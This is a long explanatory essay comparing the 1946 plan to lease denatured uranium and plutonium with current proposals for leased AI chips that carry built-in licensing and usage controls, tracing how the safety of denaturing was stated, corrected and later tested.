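# Denatured fissile material and leased AI chips with built-in controls

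## What are denatured material and controlled AI chips, and why compare them?

Denatured fissile material is uranium or plutonium that a producer has mixed with another isotope of the same element, so that it still works as reactor fuel but is less suitable for a bomb. In 1946 American planners proposed that an international body own the world's dangerous nuclear plants and lease the denatured material to nations. A controlled AI chip is an AI processor with a built-in function that reports on its use or limits it. Several recent proposals for international agreements on AI depend on such chips. In both cases a supplier changes a useful and dangerous product before handing it over, and expects the change to last once the product is in another country.

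### Uranium, plutonium and denaturing

Atoms of the same element can differ in weight, and these variants are called isotopes. They behave alike in chemical reactions, so chemical processing cannot separate them. Uranium from a mine is almost entirely uranium-238, with about 0.7% uranium-235. A neutron that strikes a uranium-235 nucleus can split it, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. When this process keeps itself going, it is called a chain reaction. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the American government document that set out the 1946 plan, explained this physics to lay readers because the plan depended on uranium being the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium, a slightly more abundant metal, cannot maintain one alone, but it can yield explosive material if there is a fair amount of uranium to start with, so the planners wanted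 control of both.

Reactors and bombs both depend on fissile material's ability to sustain a chain reaction, which a reactor holds steady and a bomb lets grow out of control. A civil fuel supply is therefore also a military risk. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Chemical methods are no help in separating the isotopes, so an enrichment plant has to use the very small difference in their weight. Most power reactors run on uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, well inside the range of low-enriched uranium, which ends at 20%. But a plant that can make reactor fuel can also enrich uranium to the much higher levels that weapon makers want. Plutonium can also be used in weapons. It forms inside reactors when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and because it is a different element from uranium, chemical processing can extract it from used fuel.

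Denaturing is meant to use the difficulty of separating isotopes as a safeguard. If a supplier dilutes concentrated uranium-235 with uranium-238, concentrating it again requires an isotope-separation plant, not just a chemical plant. Plutonium would be diluted with another isotope of plutonium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, credit the suggestion to J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war. Denaturing gave him a way to let nations keep their power stations while an international body kept everything that led to a bomb.

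### The plan of 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his Under Secretary, Dean Acheson, to work out an American position on the control of atomic energy. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power agency, advised the committee on technical matters (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). Oppenheimer drafted most of the resulting report, which the State Department released on 28 March.

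The consultants distrusted inspection. If nations ran their own uranium mines and plants under a promise of peaceful use, inspectors would have the hard task of working out whether a lawful operation served an unlawful purpose. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed to make the operation itself unlawful for everyone except a new Atomic Development Authority. Any national mine or separation plant would then be a danger signal, whatever its owner intended.

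The Authority would own the mines, the refineries, the separation plants and the large reactors that produce plutonium. It would spread these among countries so that none need fear a neighbour hosting more of them. It would even do its own research on atomic explosives, since only the best-informed body could tell which activities were safe and which were dangerous.

Nations would run the activities on the safe side of that line. A government that wanted a reactor would submit the design, obtain a licence and receive denatured plutonium or uranium-235 on lease. The first reactors would be small ones for research and others that make radioactive materials for industry and other peaceful uses. Power reactors would follow several years later, once the Authority's plants had produced enough material for them.

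Leasing the material also made the plan safer. Because the Authority remained the owner, it could set the conditions of use, and its staff could enter the buildings that held its material. Its scientists would visit research laboratories as both colleagues and inspectors, and they would often visit the power stations, which the consultants thought somewhat less safe. The Authority would also refuse reactor designs that an operator could readily convert to dangerous use. The plan therefore relied a good deal on denaturing, but not entirely. The consultants listed as unsolved the question of how the Authority would take back an activity from national control if later discoveries showed it to be dangerous.

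Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He opened by saying, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). His version left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones within three months. In December, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

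Zaidi and Dafoe think no version of the plan could have succeeded because the two powers distrusted each other too much. Doubts about denaturing did not cause the failure. Denaturing also went untested, since the Authority never came into being and no country could lease anything from it or try to cheat.

### AI chips and why governments might control them

An AI chip is a specialised data-centre processor that does enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* stresses how little it resembles consumer hardware. Nvidia's H100, a well-known example, has 80 billion transistors. Engineers count a chip's work in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Training is the long computation that builds or improves an AI model. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or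 write a program. The same chips can do both, as well as scientific computing unrelated to AI.

Training a large model takes a large building full of chips. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. An H100 chip performs very roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak, so one chip would need 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or a little over 300 years, to reach that threshold. Ten thousand of them, perfectly coordinated, would need about twelve days. In practice, chips fall well short of their peak, so real training runs take longer.

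People who want to regulate AI are drawn to computing power, or "compute". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of twenty possible controls, gives the usual reasons. Big training runs draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can deny advanced chips to a buyer, and regulators can write rules in terms of FLOP, a count of computing operations. Training data and algorithms are much harder to control. The chips also come from only a few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares the industry with the equipment covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Each item on the group's dual-use list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three.

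Horowitz and Kahn dispute that this makes chips a nuclear-style point of control. They argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, June 2025) that AI has no real counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium, no input that a supplier can so reliably keep from others. They grant that compute comes closest, and that one company, Taiwan's TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips. Their objection matters for any leasing scheme because a lease binds only a country that cannot get comparable chips elsewhere, just as the 1946 plan needed a monopoly on uranium.

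### An authority that leased chips

Some other products already have built-in controls, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls "hardware-enabled mechanisms". iPhones use them to block unauthorised applications, and Google uses them to check remotely that the chips in its data centres are still sound (CNAS, 2024). For leasing AI chips, the most important idea is the operating licence, a signed digital permission without which the chip stops working. In a January 2024 report, CNAS described a security module on the chip that would need a new licence from the manufacturer or a regulator at regular intervals.

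An international authority could take the regulator's place. It would buy or commission AI chips, keep ownership of them, and install them in member states' data centres on agreed terms. The terms might let members run finished models freely but train new ones only up to a fixed number of FLOP. The chips would carry controls to enforce the terms or at least report breaches. The authority would renew the operating licences of members that kept to the agreement and let the others' licences lapse. Like the earlier authority, which was only proposed, it could also claim a right to visit the chips because it owned them.

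No such authority exists, but several proposals include parts of it. Belfield would make access to advanced chips the main reward for joining new international institutions, and "Chips for Peace", published by Lawfare, would deny chips and data centres to states that do not comply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the FLOP used in training and track chips to verify the caps. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to the chip that would act as a trusted third party between states that do not trust one another. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) call for FLOP caps and operating licences that work without a network connection, but concede that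 neither the technology nor the political will is in place. Ansari (April 2026) places the international proposals at the conceptual or early negotiating stage and finds that the controls a treaty would need most are also the least mature.

### The comparison, and the gap

Nuclear analogies are common in writing about AI, but most of them concern scarcity. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls for governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by tracking where they are and stopping smuggling. A 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists likewise compares chips to enrichment and reprocessing, as physical inputs that the end product requires. Guerreschi, who leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, borrows from the diplomacy of 1946 and hopes for a treaty between the United States and China.

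Denaturing raises the narrower question of how a supplier can prevent misuse after it has decided to share. The 1946 planners would have given fissile material to governments they did not fully trust, relying in part on its altered composition to keep it out of bombs. A chip authority would similarly supply computing power and rely in part on altered hardware to prevent forbidden training runs. Altering the product is appealing in both cases because it is hard to monitor how customers use it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* held that inspectors alone could not police national nuclear programmes, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that an inspector in an AI data centre would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a prohibited one.

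No published work appears to compare denaturing directly with built-in chip controls. Zaidi and Dafoe come closest. They wrote their history with AI in mind, observe that international control is easier when dangerous uses can be cleanly separated from productive ones, and list denaturing among the cases where planners "gambled on technical solutions". But they discuss that gamble only in relation to atomic energy.

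The comparison is meant to measure the difference between the safety that the public and governments are told to expect and the safety they would still have against a determined state. Such a state has the leased goods on its territory, competent laboratories, money, and a willingness to break the agreement, so a control that stops a smuggler or a company looking for a loophole may still fail against it. That remaining safety can be partial. If a state would need three years and a large, visible plant to undo an alteration, a good deal of safety remains because other governments would have time to react. Little remains if the state could undo it quietly in a month.

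The gap also depends on what people say about the alteration. It can be wide even for a fairly strong control if officials claim the control will stop everybody. There is no gap if they describe a weak control accurately, though that control may be a poor reason to sign a lease.

The parallel is imperfect, and two of the differences are important. The first is that denaturing depends on the material's mix of isotopes, which a laboratory can measure, while a chip control consists of circuits, software and secret keys, and can contain errors that its designers have not noticed. Since manufacturers make chips to a common design, one error may be present in every leased chip. The second difference is that engineers can repair some errors in a chip control after delivery, whereas they cannot update a fuel rod. The flexible guarantees described above would accept updates so that such repairs are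 possible.

Plutonium and chips also age at very different rates. Plutonium-239, the main isotope in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so for treaty purposes a country that keeps leased plutonium has it permanently. Chips go out of date in years. According to Ansari, the compute that developers use for frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued for five years, a stock of chips that can handle a leading training run today would then be about a thousand times too small for one. This helps a leasing authority, because a state that broke away would soon fall behind without new deliveries. The advantage is limited, though, because an old chip still does as many calculations a day as when it was new, and, as Al Ramiah and colleagues point out, better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a capable model requires.

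## What was promised for denatured material in 1946?

The 1946 claims for denaturing fill only a few pages of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in a chapter headed "'Safe' and 'Dangerous' Activities". The five consultants who wrote the report needed a category of atomic work that nations could do for themselves, and denaturing let them include large power stations in it.

### Why the plan needed a safe category

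The consultants decided against an Atomic Development Authority that ran everything atomic. It would have been simpler to design, but they thought such a monopoly would be "hard to live under". They expected it to change American industrial practice for the worse, and they feared that its restrictions would in time erode the support on which the plan's security depended. They thought it would also cause some of the irritation, suspicion and deceit they expected from inspecting national plants. Asking so much of nations might even make an agreement impossible. They also wanted independent laboratories and companies working in the field, to keep the Authority's own experts from "bureaucratic inbreeding".

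The consultants therefore had to sort activities into two groups. They called an activity dangerous if it solved any one of the three main problems of making atomic weapons: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235 of suitable quality, and turning these into bombs. It counted as dangerous even if the other two problems remained unsolved or the plant would first need "subtle alterations". Uranium mining was dangerous on this definition, even though it is only an early step towards a bomb.

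The test for a safe activity was strict, at least as first worded. The activity had to be "physically incapable of contributing to the making of atomic weapons" with minimal supervision and whatever its operators intended, so the safeguard would not depend on a government's good faith.

### What denaturing would do

The consultants wrote that denatured uranium-235 and plutonium "do not readily lend themselves to the making of atomic explosives". They said both could still be used in power reactors, research reactors and the production of radioactive tracers, with "no essential loss of effectiveness". In the chapter, they did not name the denaturant or explain how it worked. Readers in 1946 probably knew the word "denatured" from industrial alcohol, which manufacturers make undrinkable with additives.

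The consultants thought denatured material was safer because nobody could make an effective explosive from it "by any methods we now know" without first removing the denaturant. They also doubted that anyone would find a method that skipped this step, and said that finding one would take a very major scientific and technical effort. The denaturant could be removed from both uranium and plutonium, but this required complex installations, smaller than the wartime plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and a large effort by skilled scientists and engineers.

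The word "effective" matters here because a bomb much weaker than the best available design is still a bomb. A lay reader could not tell from this passage whether denatured material would produce no nuclear explosion or only a weaker one.

### The rule

The consultants used these claims to judge which installations were safe. They regarded an installation as safe if its material was denatured and there was too little of it to make bombs, provided the installation did not produce large quantities of material suitable for bombs. If the material was denatured but plentiful, or scarce but not denatured, the installation "might also be regarded as safe", though only with some supervision. An installation was dangerous if it used or made large amounts of material that was not denatured, or "not necessarily denatured".

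It made sense to ask for both conditions because a limit on quantity at each site would not stop a government from pooling the contents of many laboratories. If every laboratory held denatured material, the pooled stock would be denatured too. The consultants made the same point about small research reactors, saying that even the combined material from many of them would offer no practical way of making weapons. In a later chapter, on the Authority's functions, they also judged that a dozen or more such reactors in one country would produce too little new fissile material to matter.

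Power stations met only one of the two conditions. The consultants had in mind reactors of 100,000 to 1,000,000 kilowatts, which would contain denatured material, but enough of it for a small number of weapons. They described this use as "more marginal from the standpoint of safety" and wanted the Authority to supervise the design, construction and operation of each reactor. They worried most that an operator might replace inert parts of the reactor with uranium or thorium, which would yield new fissile material. As a precaution, the Authority might require iron or lead structures that the operator could not remove.

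They wrote that a reactor of this kind, with no additional uranium or thorium inside, would use up its fissile material and make no more. That is hard to accept for denatured uranium, because its diluent is uranium-238, from which reactors make plutonium. The chapter did not discuss this difficulty.

### Two or three years, and half the power

The consultants listed what a government would have to do to make weapons from the material in a leased power reactor. It would have to shut the reactor down, clean the radioactive fission products out of the fuel, separate the fissile material from its denaturant, and set up plants for making the weapons. They guessed that "some two or three years" might pass between diverting one reactor's material and having a small number of bombs. They also thought the steps too "spectacular" to escape notice.

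This is a weaker kind of safety than the consultants' definition describes, under which safe material is physically incapable of contributing to weapons. If a state can turn material into weapons in two or three years, using it only takes longer, and the delay helps only if other governments notice and act in time. The consultants used "safe" in both senses, so a reader who remembered the definition but skipped the estimate would have been too confident.

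However, the consultants acknowledged that even with denaturing, about half of any large atomic power industry would remain an international monopoly. No safe installation could make the fuel for a safe power reactor. That fuel had to come from the Authority's own dangerous production plants, which would generate a great deal of power as a by-product. The consultants estimated that these plants would have to generate about one kilowatt for every kilowatt from safe, nationally run reactors, so the Authority's output would have to grow as national output did.

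The consultants themselves concluded that nobody could devise a complete atomic energy programme that was safe regardless of what its operators wanted, and that nations could have safe activities only because an international body was running dangerous ones at the same time.

### The doubts in the text

The consultants said that denatured material was unsuitable for bombs "as the art now stands", but added that developments which "do not appear to be in principle impossible" might change this. A paragraph earlier, they had called such developments dubious. A development can be both unlikely and possible, but the two remarks leave quite different impressions.

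They treated the division between safe and dangerous work as provisional. It "will not stay fixed", they wrote, and an agency not competent to keep re-examining it would not deserve confidence. They were even glad that power reactors would have to wait for fuel, because the delay would give time to study how to supervise the reactors.

### What the newspapers made of it

The consultants finished their report on 16 March 1946 and submitted it in secret. It leaked quickly, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a chronology by the historian Alex Wellerstein, and official publication followed on 28 March. The State Department sold it for 20 cents as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues. In a foreword, Secretary of State Byrnes offered it as a basis for public discussion, not a statement of policy.

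Time magazine quoted the sentence about materials that "do not readily lend themselves" to explosives, calling it a "cryptic statement" and the "heart & soul" of the document. According to Time, the plan depended on denaturing to be effective and would distribute the "harmless" materials freely. The consultants had actually proposed leasing them on the Authority's terms. The magazine's quotation marks around "harmless" may signal some reservations.

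Some newspapers passed on the doubts, though not always accurately. On 30 March, within two days of the original warning, *Controlling the Bomb* (1946), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, fairly summarised the experts' view that denatured material was unsuitable for bombs without complicated treatment. But it added that this might change through "developments that have up to the present been considered impossible". The consultants had said that such developments did not seem impossible in principle, so the article nearly reversed their meaning and made the warning much more reassuring.

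Time was only partly right to call denaturing the plan's "heart & soul", because denaturing mattered more to the plan's politics than to its security. Security rested mainly on the Authority's monopoly of mines and production plants, which would have been just as strict without denaturing. But denaturing allowed nations to do more themselves. Without it, they could still have used radioactive tracers and run some small reactors, but the Authority would have had to operate every large power station. The plan would then have come close to the total monopoly that the consultants thought governments might never accept.

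### The statement of 9 April

Twelve days after publication, the State Department (1946) issued a press release about denaturing. Major General Leslie Groves, who had commanded the wartime Manhattan Project to build the bomb, had called together twelve of its leading scientists to consider how much safety denaturants would give. All of them still worked for the project or advised it. They included Hans Bethe, who had led theoretical physics at Los Alamos; Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium; and Manson Benedict, who had headed the division that designed one of the Oak Ridge separation plants.

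These men were not opponents of the plan. Groves belonged to Acheson's committee and had signed the letter that passed the consultants' work to Byrnes. Oppenheimer and Charles Thomas, a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto, had sat on the board of consultants and also signed the statement.

The scientists said that "some public misunderstanding" had arisen, which they attributed to secrecy about the technical facts. The consultants had never claimed that a system of control could rely on denaturing alone, and such a claim would have been false. The scientists then added a fact missing from the chapter, that the denaturant is an isotope of the same element. Removing it would require plants of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge, though smaller.

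They were more careful about timing than the consultants had been. They estimated that building such plants and processing enough material for a "significant number" of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed and were ready to run, significant bomb production would still take some months. But without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, they thought it unwise to count on denaturing to provide as much as a year's delay.

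The consultants' estimate of two or three years therefore assumed, though their chapter did not say so, that the state would start work on a separation plant only after it had diverted the material. A state that planned ahead could build the plant first. The plan's safeguard against this was a ban on national separation plants. Because such plants need so much power, the consultants suggested that the Authority monitor electricity use to help detect them. They also argued that nobody could hide a secret weapons programme because "the total effort" from mine to bomb was so vast. But a government that held leased material would not need a mine, and it would need a smaller separation plant than if it started from natural uranium, so it would have to do less of the conspicuous work on which detection relied.

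In June, Bernard Baruch gave the United Nations an estimate for a different kind of violation. He said that a nation that illegally seized one of the Authority's production plants might have a bomb in 12 months, or perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret.

| Who estimated | What the state does | What it gets | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants, March | Diverts the denatured material of one power reactor | A small number of weapons | Two or three years |
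| Twelve scientists, April | Builds separation plants and runs them | Material for a significant number of bombs | One to three years |
| Twelve scientists, April | Runs separation plants that it already has | Significant bomb production | At least some months |
| Baruch, June | Seizes one of the Authority's production plants | One bomb | 12 months, perhaps much less |

These figures are only roughly comparable because they measure different outcomes. They suggest that denaturing might have provided an extra year or two against a state that had made no preparations, but very little extra time against one that had a separation plant ready.

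The statement also qualified the central technical claim. The consultants had written about uranium-235 and plutonium as if the same assurance covered both. The scientists wrote that denaturing affected the various explosives differently, and that in some cases it would "not completely preclude making atomic weapons", though it would make them less effective by a large factor. They did not say which material they meant, but later findings on plutonium made this qualification the most important sentence in the statement. The scientists were also much more cautious about civil use, where the consultants had written of "no essential loss of effectiveness". They wrote that denaturants differed in their effects there too, and that nobody could estimate the value of denaturing precisely without more technical information and more experience of atomic power.

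The scientists still favoured the idea. They thought denaturing would most probably "play a helpful part" in the proposed system, because it would let the Authority license a wider range of activities. But it could not "of itself eliminate the dangers of atomic warfare".

### What Baruch told the United Nations

By the time the plan became American policy, its discussion of denaturing had shrunk to two sentences. In his speech of 14 June 1946, under the heading of non-dangerous activities, Baruch proposed that the Authority furnish denatured materials "under lease or other arrangement" for research reactors, tracers and some power production. He noted that their use "also requires suitable safeguards", and added that denaturing "seems to have been overestimated by the public as a safety measure".

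Baruch kept the consultants' view of the dividing line, which he called "not hard and fast" and wanted the Authority to re-examine constantly. He left out their criterion and their estimate of two or three years. Governments that received the American proposal therefore heard the leasing offer together with his warning about denaturing, which was accurate, although he blamed only the public.

### The text and its readers

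Most of the exaggeration came from readers. The consultants never described denatured material as harmless, proposed to hand it out freely or made the plan's security depend on it. Anyone who finished their chapter would have read about the supervision of power reactors and the two or three years, and seen the warning about future methods.

The consultants themselves claimed that no known method could make an effective explosive from denatured material, and even a careful reader could not check this. Barnard and colleagues acknowledged in their introduction that, for security reasons, they could not include all the facts they had considered. They still believed the published facts were "a sufficient basis for a useful appraisal" of their conclusions, but this was too optimistic about denaturing. Within two weeks the twelve scientists, including two of the consultants, blamed the missing facts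 for the public's confusion.

A physicist could have filled some of the gaps. The American government had published the basic science of the bomb in the Smyth report in August 1945, though Wu notes that the report disclosed only what security allowed. According to Time, scientists all over the world could guess how denaturing worked. But that would not have told them how badly a bomb made of denatured material would perform, and legislators and newspaper readers could not guess even the method.

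Acheson's committee had foreseen that other governments would need more information to judge whether the plan was workable. It meant to release this during the United Nations talks, and estimated that doing so might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. Given that risk, it is understandable that the consultants wrote as they did, but they could have given a vaguer and more accurate assurance without revealing anything. The scientists did so on 9 April, when they wrote that denaturing would not rule out weapons in every case. They had prepared other papers at the same meeting, which the State Department did not release with the statement. A week after Baruch's speech, The Spectator (1946) called for an end to great speeches and for "close factual study" of what atomic power could do. The public still lacked the facts needed for such a study of denaturing.

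## How safe did denatured material prove to be?

Denaturing has proved a much better safeguard for uranium than for plutonium. No authority ever leased either denatured material, so the evidence comes from two similar materials in the civil nuclear industry. Low-enriched uranium is effectively denatured uranium, because it contains a great deal of uranium-238 that a weapon maker would have to remove. Reactor-grade plutonium contains isotopes other than plutonium-239, which build up as a by-product of a long stay in a reactor. These isotopes have the effects that were supposed to make denatured plutonium hard to use in weapons.

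### The barrier in reactor fuel

Uranium can explode only if a large enough share of its atoms are uranium-235. The minimum is about 6%, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025). Ordinary power-reactor fuel is only 3% to 5% uranium-235, so no bomb design could make it explode. Somewhat above the minimum, an explosion is possible in principle but requires a very large amount of uranium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, says a weapon would soon become too big to deliver.

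Ordinary reactor fuel therefore comes close to what the consultants of 1946 meant by a safe material. It falls short only because a government can enrich it further, but that is a large exception. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* calls enrichment "the main barrier" to producing uranium for weapons, and a supplier of reactor fuel has already done much of that work for the customer.

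Making reactor fuel takes most of the enrichment work needed to make weapons material. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Fuel with 4% uranium-235 has 24, and uranium enriched to 90%, a typical level for weapons, has only one for every nine atoms of uranium-235. More than four-fifths of the unwanted atoms have therefore been removed by the time the fuel reaches the reactor. The work is not quite proportional to the number of atoms removed, but by the standard measure, a supplier that enriches uranium to 4% has done roughly two-thirds of the work a weapon maker needs. At 20% enrichment, it has done about nine-tenths.

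A country without an enrichment plant cannot use denatured uranium in a weapon, but a country that has a plant can produce weapons material from it sooner than from mined uranium. This is why the twelve scientists of April 1946 refused to count on denaturing to delay a state that might already have a plant by even a year.

### What centrifuges changed

In 1946 an enrichment plant would have been hard to hide, because plants like those at Oak Ridge were enormous and used a great deal of electricity.

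Most enrichment plants now use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed so that the heavier isotope moves outwards. Centrifuge plants are much smaller and need far less power than plants of equal capacity that use gaseous diffusion, the older method. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) cites the physicist Marvin Miller's judgement that this makes them much harder to detect. They also release very little material, so monitoring the environment over a wide area does not help much.

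Inspection has improved too, at least in the plants that governments declare. Since the mid-1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks civil nuclear programmes, has analysed tiny particles collected from surfaces in enrichment plants. Miller thought this had become a significant deterrent to secretly producing highly enriched uranium there. Inspectors cannot use the method at a plant they do not suspect exists.

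Separating the isotopes still takes a specialised plant, as it did in 1946. But a government can now build that plant in an ordinary-looking building, so the warning the consultants expected from such "spectacular" work is much less certain.

### Where the 20% line came from

The first large test of sharing altered uranium began with President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. He offered to supply other countries with nuclear technology and fissile material for peaceful purposes. The programme kept the idea that a supplier could make uranium safe enough to export by limiting its enrichment, but it lacked the 1946 plan's two main safeguards, international ownership and a monopoly of dangerous plants.

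*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces how the United States chose the limit. A government directive of August 1954 required that exported reactor fuel be "of less than weapons grade". Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, then explained in a memorandum that no official had yet determined where weapons grade began.

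Hafstad regarded uranium enriched to 10% or less as safe in any quantity. He thought uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% was safe only if no country held more than a fixed total amount. He did not rule out a weapon made from 20% uranium, but thought it would "require the utmost ingenuity". The cap was meant to address the remaining risk.

Hafstad had a practical reason for setting the limit as high as 20%. American research reactors ran on weapon-grade uranium, which allows a small core and an intense supply of neutrons. With 20% fuel, a foreign reactor would need about 20% to 25% more uranium-235 than an American one, which he did not consider a large sacrifice. At lower enrichments, the reactors would have performed worse. The 20% limit was therefore a compromise between customers' demand for reactor performance and American fears that the fuel could be used in a bomb.

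The cap was based on a poor forecast by Hafstad, who expected most customers to want very low-powered reactors, many of which could run on 10% fuel. American companies instead sold larger models, and 20% fuel became the popular choice. A single reactor of a common type could use nearly all of a country's allowance. Germany and Japan, which were building several research facilities early on, would soon have exceeded theirs. The cap fell out of use, and Brown and Glaser found that officials later forgot it.

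### How the limit was given up and revived

In 1958 the United States also abandoned the 20% enrichment limit and began to export weapon-grade uranium. It chose to do so because reactors worked better with richer fuel and because it wanted allies. Buyers had not found a way around the limit, and no discovery had made it pointless. According to the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the United States and the Soviet Union used research reactors to build alliances during the Cold War and sent weapon-grade fuel to about forty countries without nuclear weapons.

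In Geneva in May 1954, Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov warned US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that spreading power reactors would increase the amount of fissile material available for weapons. He was right about the physics, because a reactor that burns uranium also makes plutonium. The Soviet government still went on to export reactors.

India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The test renewed exporters' concern about proliferation. The United States revived the 20% limit for new reactors, and in 1978 it started a programme to develop low-enriched fuels for existing ones. After the attacks of September 2001 raised fears of nuclear terrorism, the United States and Russia worked together to convert the reactors they had exported. Much of this work has involved replacing fuel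 that neither country should have exported under the 1954 rules.

In a British television programme in March 1976, George Kistiakowsky, who had run the explosives division at Los Alamos during the war, said that Atoms for Peace had "become a threat to the nuclear peace of the world". He was most concerned about countries with both a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from used fuel. He thought that such a country needed only a political decision and "a year or two of inexpensive technical effort" to make its first bombs. His estimate is shorter than the consultants' two or three years for a leased power reactor, and it includes no time for removing a denaturant.

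When officials later revived the 20% limit, they dropped Hafstad's cap on quantity and judged the material by its enrichment alone. Hafstad had thought uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% acceptable only in limited amounts, because a weapon was conceivable with more. The IAEA now classes uranium below 20% as "indirect use" material, meaning that a state must enrich it further, or turn it into another fissile material in a reactor, before it can be used in a weapon. Brown and Glaser point out that this does not entirely agree with Hafstad's analysis.

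### The new dispute over fuel just below 20%

For decades the missing condition mattered little, because most power reactors used fuel enriched to less than 5% and research reactors were small. Designers of new reactors now want fuel enriched to 10–20%, known as high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), and some designs would need tonnes of it.

In June 2024 five specialists, including the weapons physicist Richard Garwin, argued in the journal Science that HALEU enriched above about 12% could be used in practical weapons (summarised in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Analysis Published in Science*, 2024). If such fuel became standard without new restrictions, they wrote, countries that had it would be "only days away from a bomb" and other governments would have almost no chance to intervene. They suggested limiting power-reactor fuel to 10% or 12% enrichment, almost exactly the limit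 Hafstad had set for uranium that was safe in any quantity.

The American Nuclear Society, a professional body for nuclear engineers and scientists, rejected the conclusion, saying that making a working explosive from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with certain types of fuel. It also thought the United States would be unwise to redefine the material on its own. The two sides disagree mainly about engineering, and weapons laboratories hold the evidence that could settle the question.

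Official statements have not settled the question either. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which manages the American nuclear stockpile, said in January 2025 that it had regularly evaluated the risks but that most of its reports were classified. It was preparing to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Its administrator, Jill Hruby, listed the quantity, enrichment and form of the fuel among the factors that matter, along with the type of reactor. Hafstad had also considered quantity and enrichment together in his memorandum.

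Meanwhile, World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026) reported a third round of conditional HALEU commitments in July 2026, for a NASA mission to Mars and a small reactor for the US Air Force. Neither involves a foreign customer, so the proliferation risk is small, but the 2024 article was about what would happen if the fuel became an international standard.

The dispute over HALEU does not weaken the case for ordinary fuel. Even HALEU's critics say that fuel enriched below 5% cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, and they want future reactors to stay closer to that level. Denaturing works well when the fuel contains a lot of uranium-238, but its value becomes doubtful as designers reduce that amount.

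### Why plutonium was different

Plutonium-240 builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It gives off neutrons that can start a weapon's chain reaction too early, so that the weapon blows itself apart before much of the material has reacted. Other unwanted isotopes add heat and radiation, which make the material harder to handle.

These effects are why weapon makers prefer plutonium with about 93% plutonium-239. The safety of a lease depends on how much they reduce the danger. A government that took denatured plutonium might get no nuclear explosion, a weak one, or a weapon nearly as good as any other. In 1946 the public had no test result showing which to expect.

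The United States carried out such a test underground in Nevada in 1962 and kept it secret until July 1977, the year President Carter halted the reprocessing of used fuel in the United States. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* says that the test succeeded, with a yield below 20 kilotons, and confirmed that reactor-grade plutonium could be used as a nuclear explosive.

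For thirty-one years after the consultants' report, people outside the secret programmes could not cite a test when they discussed whether denatured plutonium would explode. During that time governments built reactors and reprocessing plants, and some stockpiled separated plutonium for civil use.

### From "could it explode?" to "how well?"

J. Carson Mark, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote for a wider audience in *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium* (Mark, 1993). The paper considered whether a terrorist group or a state close to having nuclear weapons could get a significantly damaging explosion from the plutonium in ordinary power-reactor fuel. He wrote that the relevant information had long been public, and that he was assembling it because doubts persisted in some policy circles.

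His calculations showed a range of outcomes in which the chain reaction would start early and reduce the yield, often severely, but still produce a nuclear explosion. Even Gerald Marsh and George Stanford, two physicists who think the danger is exaggerated, accept this result and say it is why reactor-grade plutonium must be under safeguards.

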